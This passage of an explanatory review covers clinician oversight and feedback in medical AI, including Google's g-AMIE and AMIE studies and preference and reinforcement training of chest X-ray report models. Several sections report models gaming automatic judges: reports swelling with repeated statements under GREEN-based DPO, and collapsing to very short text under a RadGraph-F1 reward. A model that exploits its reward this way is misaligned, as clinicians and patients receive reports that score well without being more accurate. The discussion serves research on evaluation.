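Google tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 scripted cases. Each actor went through the same case by text chat once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician with up to about five years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to avoid giving personal medical advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results in the cockpit without knowing who had conducted each interview. Another 19 physicians rated the consultations, notes and decisions.

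| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interviews without personal medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message to patient accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewing physician's experience rated fair or better | 80% | 75% | 65% |

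(An AI model scored the diagnoses against the correct answers in the scripts.)

g-AMIE did better than both human groups on most measures, but the test suited it. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses as they question a patient. They also had to type, while a language model can produce long, polite replies almost instantly. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how good these clinicians are in practice.

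Reviewing a case from g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Most of the time saved probably came from physicians not having to interview the patient themselves. Within the new study, physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

All three groups' notes went through the same cockpit, so comparing the groups cannot show whether the 10 physicians improved its design. Google could test this by giving the same notes to reviewers using either the cockpit or a screen designed without physicians, then comparing how long they take and how many errors they miss.

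### Editing did not reliably improve the notes

The cockpit is meant to keep patients safe by letting a physician correct the AI. The reviewing physicians judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change. They corrected invented details, added tests and sometimes recommended more urgent care. Such corrections can be important for diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

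But independent raters found that editing improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and reduced it in 21.7%. When humans had done the interviews, editing improved the diagnoses in 20% of the physicians' cases and 16.7% of the other interviewers' cases. g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so editing was less likely to improve them and more likely to make them worse. Raters also judged that physicians failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

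The results show that letting a physician edit every line does not guarantee a better final version, but they do not show that the AI can go unsupervised. The raters may have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note should contain, and their scores may not have captured the value of removing a small but dangerous error. The reviewers also had no special training for the task.

### AMIE with real patients

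*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 study in which AMIE interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses and presented them as something to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the conversation and a summary before the appointment.

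A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in distress or the AI's answers could cause harm. No supervisor had to stop a chat. This is encouraging, but with 100 chats, the 95% upper limit for the true rate of chats that need stopping is about 3%. The clinic had also excluded patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had mental health complaints. Live supervision takes a physician's time for the whole chat, which g-AMIE's delayed review was meant to avoid.

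Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%. Raters who did not know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the overall quality of their diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before seeing the patient, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent.

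The doctors found AMIE's output useful and felt better prepared, and patients were highly satisfied. Brodeur and colleagues had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without using AMIE, so the study cannot show whether AMIE saved time or improved anyone's health.

### Did clinicians' feedback train the models?

Neither the Microsoft-led team nor the g-AMIE team describes training a model on clinicians' comments or edits. The radiology sketches did not use a model, so the 13 clinicians could influence only the design. Some members of the Microsoft-led team also built models that write X-ray reports, and the clinicians' comments may have affected their later choices, but Yildirim and colleagues report no link.

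Google built g-AMIE on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, and controlled it mainly with prompts. The team refined one of these prompts using labels from medical students, who marked where earlier AI conversations contained personal medical advice. The prompt instructs a second AI component that checks each reply before the patient sees it. When three raters judged whether 1,309 replies contained such advice, their agreement was 80%.

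For the Boston study, Google switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro without fine-tuning it on medical data. The team used extensive feedback from clinical experts to revise the prompts and the stages of the conversation, but this feedback did not change the model's weights.

Developers could turn the physicians' edits in the cockpit into preference pairs, treating each edited note as better than the AI's original. But the edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better, and many only shortened the text. A model trained on all of them might learn to write shorter notes without getting better at diagnosis. Google would get more useful training data if physicians also recorded why they made each change, so that developers could separate medical corrections from stylistic ones.

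## Training X-ray report models on preferences

Several research teams have trained X-ray report models on preference pairs, although Google did not train its models on physicians' edits. In most of the teams' projects, software chose the better report in each pair, and radiologists contributed only the old reports it used for comparison.

### From a choice to a training signal

Suppose a radiologist reads two drafts for the same chest X-ray and prefers draft A to draft B. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each draft has a hidden quality score, or reward, and that the choice depends on the difference between the two:

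Probability of choosing A = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two drafts, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the drafts are equally good, the probability that a radiologist picks A is 50%. If A is one point better, it is 73%, and if A is three points better, it is 95%. The formula allows for radiologists who sometimes pick the worse draft, but it assumes that they all share one scale of quality. If half want short reports and half want long ones, the formula will treat both kinds as equally good, which suits neither group.

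Nobody can observe the rewards directly, so developers can train a second model, the reward model, to estimate them. For every pair, its training reduces −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is small when the preferred draft scores much higher. (All logarithms here are natural.) Reinforcement learning then adjusts the report model to write drafts that score well. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation*, give the quantity that this step tries to raise, averaged over many drafts:

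r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The input x is the X-ray with its instruction, and y is a draft. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write that draft, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could drift into writing strange text that happens to get high rewards.

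Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does without the reward model. It treats the change in a draft's probability since the start of training as the draft's reward, and puts this into the Bradley–Terry formula:

Loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

The preferred draft is y₁ and the rejected one is y₂. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the part inside σ, called the margin, is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred draft by 2 and lowers that of the rejected draft by 3. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.47. Compared with the start, the model is now about seven times as likely to write the preferred draft and about one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one.

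The loss depends only on the difference between the two drafts' changes in log-probability, so it would also be 0.47 if the preferred draft's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the other's by 6.

### How CheXalign replaced the radiologist

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes radiologists' feedback as the gold standard for this kind of training, but too expensive to collect at scale. The Stanford-led team wanted preference pairs for up to 148,000 X-rays. At one minute per X-ray, a radiologist would need almost 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

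The team instead used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston emergency department with the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. It produced the pairs in three steps:

1. A model that developers had already fine-tuned on reference reports wrote four drafts for each X-ray.
2. An automatic judge compared the text of each draft with the reference report and gave it a score. The judge did not use the image.
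3. The draft with the highest score became the preferred one, and the draft with the lowest became the rejected one. The team dropped an X-ray if all four scores were equal.

Hein and colleagues tried two judges, GREEN and BERTScore. GREEN is a language model that compares the clinical findings in two reports. BERTScore is a general-purpose measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

The researchers trained the report model CheXagent on 80,000 X-rays with DPO and four related methods. LC-DPO adds a term for length, and IPO changes the loss to reduce overfitting. ORPO adds a penalty for rejected drafts to ordinary fine-tuning and needs no frozen copy of the model. KTO needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each draft, which a hospital could collect more easily than comparisons. They trained a newer model, CheXagent-2, on the full 148,000 X-rays, but only with DPO.

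The team tested the models with CheXbert, a program that reads a report and fills in 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture and "no finding". Each score below is the average of four versions of the F1 score, which measures how well the labels for a model's reports matched those for the reference reports.

| Model and training method | Pairs chosen by GREEN | Pairs chosen by BERTScore |
|---|---:|---:|
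| CheXagent, before preference training | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| CheXagent, DPO | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent, LC-DPO | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| CheXagent, IPO | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| CheXagent, KTO | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| CheXagent, ORPO | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| CheXagent-2, before preference training | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| CheXagent-2, DPO | 56.4 | 55.0 |

CheXagent improved with every method, most of all with pairs from BERTScore. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that training exploited weaknesses in GREEN. The stronger CheXagent-2 improved little. Both models did about as well as before on six other tasks, such as answering questions about an image.

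Scores for individual conditions sometimes changed much more than the averages. After training on BERTScore's pairs, CheXagent-2's average was almost unchanged, but its F1 for pneumonia fell from 28% to 7%. Training on GREEN's pairs instead raised it to 33%. A radiologist choosing between these models would care much more about that difference than about one point on the average.

### Why the reports grew longer

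Before preference training, CheXagent's reports averaged 56 words, close to the 58 words of the reference reports. With the DPO settings that produced the highest GREEN scores, they averaged 140 words. Most of the added text repeated statements already in the report. The preferred drafts in the training data were only about 7% longer than the rejected ones, so training seems to have greatly amplified a small bias toward length.

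Hein and colleagues corrected the judge's score for length:

Length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(words in draft / words in reference, 1)

A draft that scores 0.6 but is twice as long as the reference gets 0.3, while a short draft gets no bonus. The team used the corrected score to choose between training settings, but lacked the computing power to select new pairs with it and retrain. With the new settings, DPO's reports averaged 69 words and KTO's 56. The results in the table come from these settings, so KTO's improvement did not depend on longer reports.

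A 140-word draft that says twice that there is no pneumothorax can score higher than a more useful draft. A radiologist would probably have noticed this problem after reading a few drafts.

The team picked three X-rays, and one radiologist marked correct and incorrect statements in 18 drafts, six for each image. In one case, CheXagent-2 had missed fluid around both lungs, and both retrained versions found it. The versions trained on GREEN's pairs seemed better than those trained on BERTScore's, although CheXagent's CheXbert scores had ranked them in the opposite order. Three hand-picked cases are too few to show which ranking is right, and Hein and colleagues say the evaluation needs a larger study with radiologists.

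### How radiologists' judgment enters an automatic judge

Researchers can test an automatic judge by having radiologists compare each draft with the reference report and note the errors, then checking whether the judge gives worse scores to drafts with more errors. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) names ReXVal as one set of radiologists' annotations that researchers use for this.

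Such annotations can also shape the metric used to score drafts. RadCliQ, which was designed to agree with experts, is a weighted sum of simpler measures, including overlap in wording, BERTScore and the number of matching medical terms. If radiologists find many errors in drafts that lack the right medical terms but few in drafts that only use unusual phrasing, a formula fitted to their annotations would give more weight to the terms than to the phrasing.

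Once the judge exists, developers can apply the radiologists' judgment to new drafts without asking them again. In CheXalign, each judge scored almost 600,000 drafts for CheXagent-2 alone. But scoring at this scale also repeats the judge's mistakes, and no radiologist sees the drafts in which they occur.

Counting errors may also be a poor guide to what radiologists prefer, because they consider some errors much worse than others. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduces another language-model judge and a test of preferences called RadPref. Three specialists in heart and lung imaging rated two drafts for each of 100 cases, on a scale from 1 ("completely wrong or clinically dangerous") to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference report). The new judge matched their preferences better than older judges did, and agreed with the radiologists almost as closely as they agreed with each other. However, the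 specialists rated the drafts against the reference report, so their standard could omit findings that the report missed.

Judges can also mistake a difference in style for a difference in content. Jeong and colleagues had a language model rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, for example by shortening the list of normal findings. Thirteen radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports and found that only six differed from the originals in a way that could change a patient's treatment.

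These harmless changes could change the scores a lot. In one case, a model's draft missed an old nodule in the left lung but correctly reported that the lining of the lungs was normal. GREEN gave the draft 0.833, but gave it 0 when the reference summarized the normal findings more briefly. The rewriting also changed which model looked best. RadCliQ originally rated the model Libra above CheXOne on MIMIC-CXR. Libra kept a clear lead under only two of the 12 rewritings, while CheXOne was clearly ahead under six. The judge from *CRIMSON* was the most stable, partly because it ignores normal findings.

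Jeong and colleagues tested only how judges score reports, but the same weakness could affect training. A model trained on a judge's choices may learn to list normal findings the way one Boston hospital does. That could help if the model is used at that hospital, and Jeong and colleagues recommend reference reports that follow local habits. It would help less in the remote Kenyan clinics that need longer guidance.

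### Can one model suit radiologists who want different things?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, start from the observation that radiologists have different priorities. Some may care most about fluent text and others about clinical accuracy. The researchers trained a single model with reinforcement learning on a weighted reward:

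Reward = p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂, where p₁ + p₂ = 1

In the main test on MIMIC-CXR, r₁ measures how many of the draft's words also appear in the reference, and r₂ is the F1 score for CheXbert's labels. The model receives the weights p₁ and p₂ along with the image. Training uses many combinations of these weights, so a user can later change them without retraining.

The weights worked as intended. Shifting all the weight from wording to the labels lowered the word score from 0.416 to 0.392 and raised the F1 from 0.316 to 0.353. In one example, the version tuned for wording left out a mildly enlarged heart that the other version mentioned.

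But it is hard to imagine a radiologist choosing the first version. Xiao and colleagues based the two "preferences" on standard text metrics rather than asking radiologists what they disagreed about. The radiologists in the Microsoft-led project wanted more practical things, such as bullet points or to write the "impression" themselves. A model could learn to follow such preferences only if developers first identified them and built rewards that measure them.

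### Training without a fixed set of preferences

Some projects, such as UniRG, use a judge's scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Others still use DPO but change the source of the preference pairs.

In a 2025 paper, Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on its own reports in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote reports, and the researchers used each of three metrics (GREEN, RadCliQ and RadGraph-F1, which compares medical terms and the relations between them) to make 10,000 preference pairs from them. They then retrained the model on these pairs and used it to write the reports for the next round. When they gave GREEN all the weight, the model's GREEN score on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.289 to 0.341.

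Since the same judges selected the pairs and measured the result, part of this gain may come from the model learning to score well with these judges. CheXbert F1, which was not one of the three training goals, also rose, from 0.476 to as much as 0.516. This is better evidence of progress, though CheXbert also compares reports with the reference rather than the image. Repeated rounds could amplify a judge's bias, such as GREEN's apparent bias towards longer reports. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not match what clinicians need.

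*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) used no judge during training. It treated the reference report as preferred and a randomly chosen report on another X-ray as rejected. The model can learn from such pairs that a report has to fit the image, but it will rarely learn the difference between two plausible drafts, because the rejected report is usually about a quite different case.

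The method improved RadCliQ scores for all five model versions on two large collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. On a third collection with a different reporting style, which the team had not used for this training, three of the five versions got slightly worse.

A radiologist with 15 years of experience then compared reports from one model before and after training, preferring the new version in 33 of 100 cases and the old one in seven, with 60 ties. This is the most direct evidence that any of these methods improves reports in a radiologist's judgment, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it reflects one person's opinion, and Samokhin and colleagues do not say whether the radiologist knew which version was which. One report they present as an improvement describes the fluid around the right lung as "large" in one sentence and "small to moderate" in the next.

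Using a reference report as the preferred text has another drawback, because it differs from the model's draft in wording as well as in medical content. In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Their software lists findings that are invented, missing, or wrongly described as present or absent in the draft. GPT-4o then corrects these findings but otherwise keeps the draft's wording, and the result becomes the preferred text. When the team used the reference reports instead, word-overlap scores rose slightly but clinical scores fell.

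This resembles how a careful radiologist edits a draft. But GPT-4o takes its corrections from the old report, so it cannot detect anything that the report's author left out.

### What a reference report cannot tell the model

Radiologists write reports to answer a doctor's question, so they may leave out things they can see. If a doctor in intensive care wants to know whether a tube is in the right place, the radiologist may not mention that the patient's heart is slightly enlarged. A model trained on the report will treat this omission as evidence that the heart is normal.

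*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often X-ray reports leave out findings. Two radiologists looked at X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and the team compared their findings with the original reports. The reports did not mention 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%), 21 of 55 cases of partly collapsed lung (38%) and 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs (11%). The team counted a finding if either radiologist thought it was probably present, so some of these omissions may be findings radiologists would disagree on.

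If a reference report omits a real finding, such as an enlarged heart, a judge that compares drafts with that report may score the better draft lower. A draft that mentions the enlarged heart matches the reference less closely than one that doesn't. DPO would then train the model to leave the finding out. A better judge would not solve the problem if it relied on the same report.

Kobayashi and colleagues propose a correction. For each finding, a language model edits a draft into two versions, one that mentions the finding and one that does not. If the original report mentions the finding, the first version is the better one. If the report is silent, the method treats the answer as unknown and uses an estimate of how common the finding really is:

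Corrected loss = α × M − α × N + T

The number α is the estimated share of all X-rays that show the finding. M is the average DPO loss for preferring the version with the finding, measured on X-rays whose reports mention it. N is the average loss for preferring the version without the finding on those same X-rays, and T is the same loss as N averaged over all X-rays. T wrongly includes patients who have the finding, so α × N is subtracted to remove their expected contribution.

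In a controlled test, the researchers deleted findings from up to 30% of the reports that had mentioned them. As they deleted more, ordinary DPO missed more cases, but the corrected method still found about 76%. On 500 real X-rays labelled by five radiologists, the corrected method recovered more of the omitted findings than DPO, but the sample was too small to establish a consistent improvement.

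The correction did not help with enlarged hearts, the finding that radiologists most often omitted from reports. The method assumes that radiologists omit a finding at random, but the enlarged hearts they mentioned differed measurably from those they left out. Talking briefly with radiologists could help, since they may be able to explain when they leave a finding out.

Reference reports can also contain information that is not in the image. A radiologist may call the heart "stable" after comparing the image with last month's X-ray. A model trained on such reports learns to write "stable" even when it has only one image. The radiologist in the CheXalign study had to mark these statements in a separate colour because nobody could tell from the image whether they were true.

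### Radiologists' part in the six projects

| Project | Part in training, apart from the old reports | Part in checking the data or results |
|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | None described | One radiologist marked 18 drafts |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | None described | None described |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | None described | None described |
| Samokhin and colleagues | None | One radiologist compared reports for 100 cases |
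| Hu and colleagues | None described for X-rays; endoscopists labelled terms for a separate endoscopy model | None described |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | One radiologist helped choose the types of findings | Two looked for omissions; one audited edited reports; five had labelled the test images |

None of these projects turned a radiologist's choice between two drafts into a training pair. Kobayashi and colleagues came closest to involving radiologists in the design, because a radiologist helped decide which findings the training should target. Their project is also the one that had radiologists question the reference reports.

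Hospitals already produce some of the missing data when a senior radiologist revises a preliminary report. *RADAR* (2026) uses such revisions of CT reports to test how well models can review a report. GPT-4o listed the differences between the preliminary and final versions, and a radiologist removed incorrect suggestions. A radiologist with ten years of experience then labeled each edit's correctness, severity and type.

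Developers could also train models on such revisions, and labels like these would let them give more weight to a missed tumour than to a missing measurement. Unlike an automatic judge, the senior radiologist can look at the image and correct anything the first report missed. A second radiologist would need to check a sample of the revisions, because g-AMIE's reviewers sometimes made its diagnoses worse.

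Marks on fewer than 200 queries were enough to train a useful reranker for New Jersey's public defenders. Similarly, developers could use a few hundred choices by radiologists who can see the images to test an automatic judge, or help train one, before it scores the rest of the 148,000 X-rays.

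## Reinforcement learning with clinical rewards

Most of the preference methods described so far learn from pairs that software chose before training began. Reinforcement learning can instead score the drafts a model writes during training, so the feedback reflects the model's current mistakes. This requires a very large number of scores, so developers use automatic measures of report quality as rewards. Radiologists influence those measures mainly through work they did earlier.

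### How GRPO works

Many recent projects use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each draft with other drafts for the same X-ray, so developers don't need a second model to predict how good a score to expect. Each update has four steps:

1. The vision-language model receives an X-ray and an instruction, and writes several reports. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
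2. A reward function scores each report, usually by comparing it with the reference report.
3. The method turns each score into an "advantage", which measures how far the report is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes above-average reports more likely and below-average ones less likely, within limits.

The advantage is:

Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

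Suppose four reports receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.218, so the advantages are about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61. Training pushes the model strongly towards the fourth report, strongly away from the first, and slightly away from the other two.

Two limits keep the model from changing too much. The first applies to each update and uses the ratio between a report's new probability and its probability when the model wrote it:

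Gain = the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (limited ratio × advantage)

With typical settings, the limited ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. If the best report becomes 10% more likely, its gain is 1.1 × 1.61 = 1.77. At 20%, the gain reaches 1.93, and making the report even more likely in that update doesn't increase it. In practice, many versions apply this limit to each word or part of a word. The second limit is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, like the one in earlier preference methods.

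GRPO measures each report only against the others in its group. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08 would produce the same advantages as the example above, even though all four reports would be poor. If every report gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that X-ray.

### What UniRG-CXR's reward measures

Microsoft's UniRG-CXR is one of the largest applications of GRPO to X-ray reports. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, fine-tuned it on reference reports, then trained it with GRPO, sampling 16 reports per X-ray. The data covered more than 560,000 examinations from over 80 institutions. Besides the current X-ray, the model can use the reason for the examination and the patient's previous image and report.

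The first stage of reinforcement learning used this reward:

Reward = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × SembScore + 0.377 × RadGraph-F1

SembScore compares the 14 labels that CheXbert assigns to the draft and to the reference report. The weights come from RadCliQ. BLEU, a fourth measure that counts matching word sequences, has a weight of zero. Radiologists influenced the reward by writing the reference reports and by providing the judgments that RadCliQ is designed to match.

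In the second stage, the researchers added a reward for avoiding errors:

Error reward = 0.5 / (number of errors + 1)

CheXprompt, a language-model judge, counts the errors in a draft by comparing it with the reference report. A draft with no errors earns 0.5 and a draft with one error earns 0.25, but the scores for four and five errors differ by less than 0.02. On a difficult X-ray where every draft has four or five errors, the other measures will therefore decide most of the ranking. The formula also gives every error the same weight, however dangerous it is.

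### How UniRG-CXR performed

According to CheXprompt, the judge used in training, 21.3% of UniRG-CXR's reports had no errors, compared with 16.1% for MedVersa and 3.1% for MedGemma, two earlier medical models. Only 14.8% had four or more errors, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma. This is clear progress, but almost four in five of UniRG-CXR's reports still had at least one error, while most of the radiologists in the Microsoft-led design project were willing to correct no more than one draft in ten. The gap is large, although the two figures measure different things, since a radiologist might ignore some of the errors CheXprompt counts.

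Liu and colleagues also report that UniRG-CXR beat the previous best model by more than 50% on two of the four test sets in ReXrank, a public ranking of X-ray report models. The score is 1/RadCliQ, and a lower RadCliQ is better. If RadCliQ falls from 1.2 to 0.8, 1/RadCliQ rises by 50%, so a 50% gain does not mean 50% fewer mistakes in the reports. The first stage of training also directly targeted this measure.

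To see how the model handled unfamiliar hospitals, the researchers trained a version without the Indiana University collection, then tested it on that collection and on 11,815 examinations from a private dataset. It did better than earlier models on both. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than one hospital's phrasing, but both test sets are American, so the results do not show how it would work in Kenya or Denmark.

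UniRG-CXR scored similarly across patient groups defined by sex, age and race, and it outscored the second-best model in every group. But the CheXpert Plus test set used for this comparison has only 200 examinations. Some groups must be small, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference between groups.

UniRG-CXR also made good use of earlier examinations, which radiologists had asked for in both design projects. Liu and colleagues compared several models with a program that simply copied the patient's previous report. UniRG-CXR clearly beat this program, even when the patient's condition had changed, while GPT-5 and MedGemma barely did.

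Four radiologists then rated reports from UniRG-CXR, GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa. They had the current and previous X-rays, so they could notice findings missing from the reference report. They gave UniRG-CXR the highest ratings and found the fewest errors in its reports, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with automatic evaluators. The radiologists' overall agreement was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect.

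The radiologists also sorted serious errors into false statements and omissions. Developers could use such categories to penalize a missed finding more than an invented one, but the radiologists made these judgments after training, so their feedback did not change the model. Comments from radiologists in a pilot led the researchers to improve the rating screen.

### What the reward contributed

Liu and colleagues trained several versions on MIMIC-CXR alone to separate the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

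| Training | BERTScore | SembScore | RadGraph-F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.293 | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
| Both | 0.449 | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

Either method alone produced most of the improvement, and combining them worked best. Some of the combined version's lead may come from extra training, since it had three rounds of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, while the others had three rounds in total.

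Other comparisons changed the reward. Training on BLEU alone gave a much worse RadCliQ score than training on the full reward. Without the CheXprompt reward, the number of errors per report fluctuated during training without lasting improvement, while the full reward steadily reduced it. In both cases the researchers measured success with a metric included in the full reward, so the results are stronger evidence that training improved what it rewarded than that the reward was the right one.

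In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on more than a million image-text pairs to produce a new version of their model RadVLM. They then trained it with GRPO, using four different rewards. The table includes two versions of CheXbert F1. One pools all findings, so common ones dominate, and the other gives each of the 14 labels equal weight.

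| Reward | CheXbert F1, pooled (%) | CheXbert F1, equal weight (%) | GREEN (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 93 |

GLEU only measures overlap in wording, yet it did about as well as RadCliQ on these three measures. RadCliQ's pooled score was one point higher, and GLEU's lead on GREEN may be partly due to its longer reports. So most of the improvement did not depend on a reward designed to match radiologists' judgment. The comparison is weak evidence of what radiologists would prefer, because the team tested the reports only with automatic measures.

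RadGraph-F1 was a poor choice of reward. The model learned to raise its score by writing very short reports, and every other measure got worse, even though RadGraph-F1 sounds more clinical than a measure of matching words. CheXalign's reports had become too long under a different judge, so limiting length alone would not solve the general problem.

### Does "thinking" first help?

Language models often solve mathematics problems better if they write out their reasoning before answering. Gundersen and colleagues tested whether this also helps with X-rays. They gave a much larger model an X-ray and the correct answer, and asked it to write reasoning that might lead to that answer. They used about 28,000 such examples to teach RadVLM to reason this way, then trained both this version and the original with GRPO.

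The thinking version learned more slowly than the version that answered directly, and its report scores ended up nearly the same, with a pooled CheXbert F1 of 56.3% compared with 57.0%. It was no better overall at marking where a finding appears in the image, and it takes more computing power to run.

Reasoning could still be useful for radiology. The larger model knew the answer when it wrote the examples, so they may resemble a justification more than a real search of the image. Gundersen and colleagues suggest asking expert radiologists to design better examples. That would give practitioners a new role in training, but they would have to explain judgments they may make in seconds.

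### Written rules and the judgment of four physicians

DobicVLM comes from a much smaller project, by the company Dobic Health and its partners in Nigeria. Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026), in *DobicVLM*, had about 1,000 pairs of X-rays and reports from one health facility. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B on them and then used GRPO with six drafts per X-ray. The reward follows rules that anyone can read:

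- 30% for having the right section headings
- 30% for the share of listed anatomical terms, such as "cardiac silhouette", that the report mentions
- 35% for overlap in wording between the draft's conclusion and the reference report's conclusion
- 5% for a suitable length

Such rules are much easier for a hospital to inspect and change than a neural network that produces scores. But only the part of the reward for overlap in wording depends on what is wrong with the patient, so a draft that had all the headings, mentioned every listed body part and called each one normal would earn 65% of the maximum reward on any X-ray.

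Two radiologists and two other doctors, all in Nigeria, then rated reports on 69 new cases without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how often they found each aspect acceptable.

| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | MedGemma before training (%) | DobicVLM (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate conclusion | 10.7 | 26.3 | 27.2 |
| Medical terminology | 82.3 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Few or no invented findings | 41.0 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
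| Completeness | 70.0 | 62.7 | 60.2 |
| Appropriate referral | 36.1 | 48.3 | 30.9 |

DobicVLM scored 0.9 points higher than its base model on accurate conclusions, a difference of less than one case in 69. It did somewhat worse on invented findings and completeness, and much worse on referrals, which are recommendations for further tests or care. Completeness fell even though nearly a third of the reward was for mentioning body parts. A doctor may want a full account of the problem, but the checklist only covers the names of organs.

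Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that referrals got worse because the reward compared only the conclusions and had no separate component for recommendations, which they plan to add. The physicians' ratings were useful but came too late to change this model. If the same physicians had rated 20 drafts before the main training run, they might well have noticed the missing referrals.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of GRPO from that of fine-tuning, because the table includes the original MedGemma but not the model after fine-tuning alone.

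### Learning from where radiologists look

*Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on radiologists' eye movements. The recordings of these movements came from an existing dataset, for which a camera tracked five radiologists' eyes 1,000 times per second while they dictated reports. The dataset contains 3,032 recordings covering 2,616 different X-rays, and the team used 2,442 of the recordings for training.

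Whenever a radiologist mentioned a finding, the researchers took the points the radiologist had looked at during the previous 2.5 seconds. They grouped nearby points and turned the groups into short videos showing the order in which the radiologist had looked at them. Their model, GazeX, learned to predict which areas belonged to a finding, to follow the radiologists' path, and to put shuffled videos back in order. The training was supervised, so GazeX learned to imitate stored examples and received no rewards for its own attempts.

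GazeX's predicted locations correlated with the radiologists' at about 0.63 both horizontally and vertically, compared with 0.44 and 0.37 for another model. Removing the exercises on paths or order noticeably lowered the quality of its reports. Eye movements therefore seem to contain useful information that the text of a report lacks.

Gaze recordings are also practical to collect because radiologists produce them during ordinary work, without having to fill in a form or choose between drafts. But they show only where someone looked, not whether a draft is right. A radiologist may stare at a rib because it is broken or because of an odd shadow that turns out to be harmless.

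The test data did not include rare diseases, and Lee and colleagues have not yet tested whether GazeX helps radiologists work faster or miss fewer findings. In one comparison, GazeX found more of the agreed findings than one of the five radiologists did. Agreed findings were those reported by a majority of the same five radiologists, so a finding that only one of them correctly noticed would count as an error.

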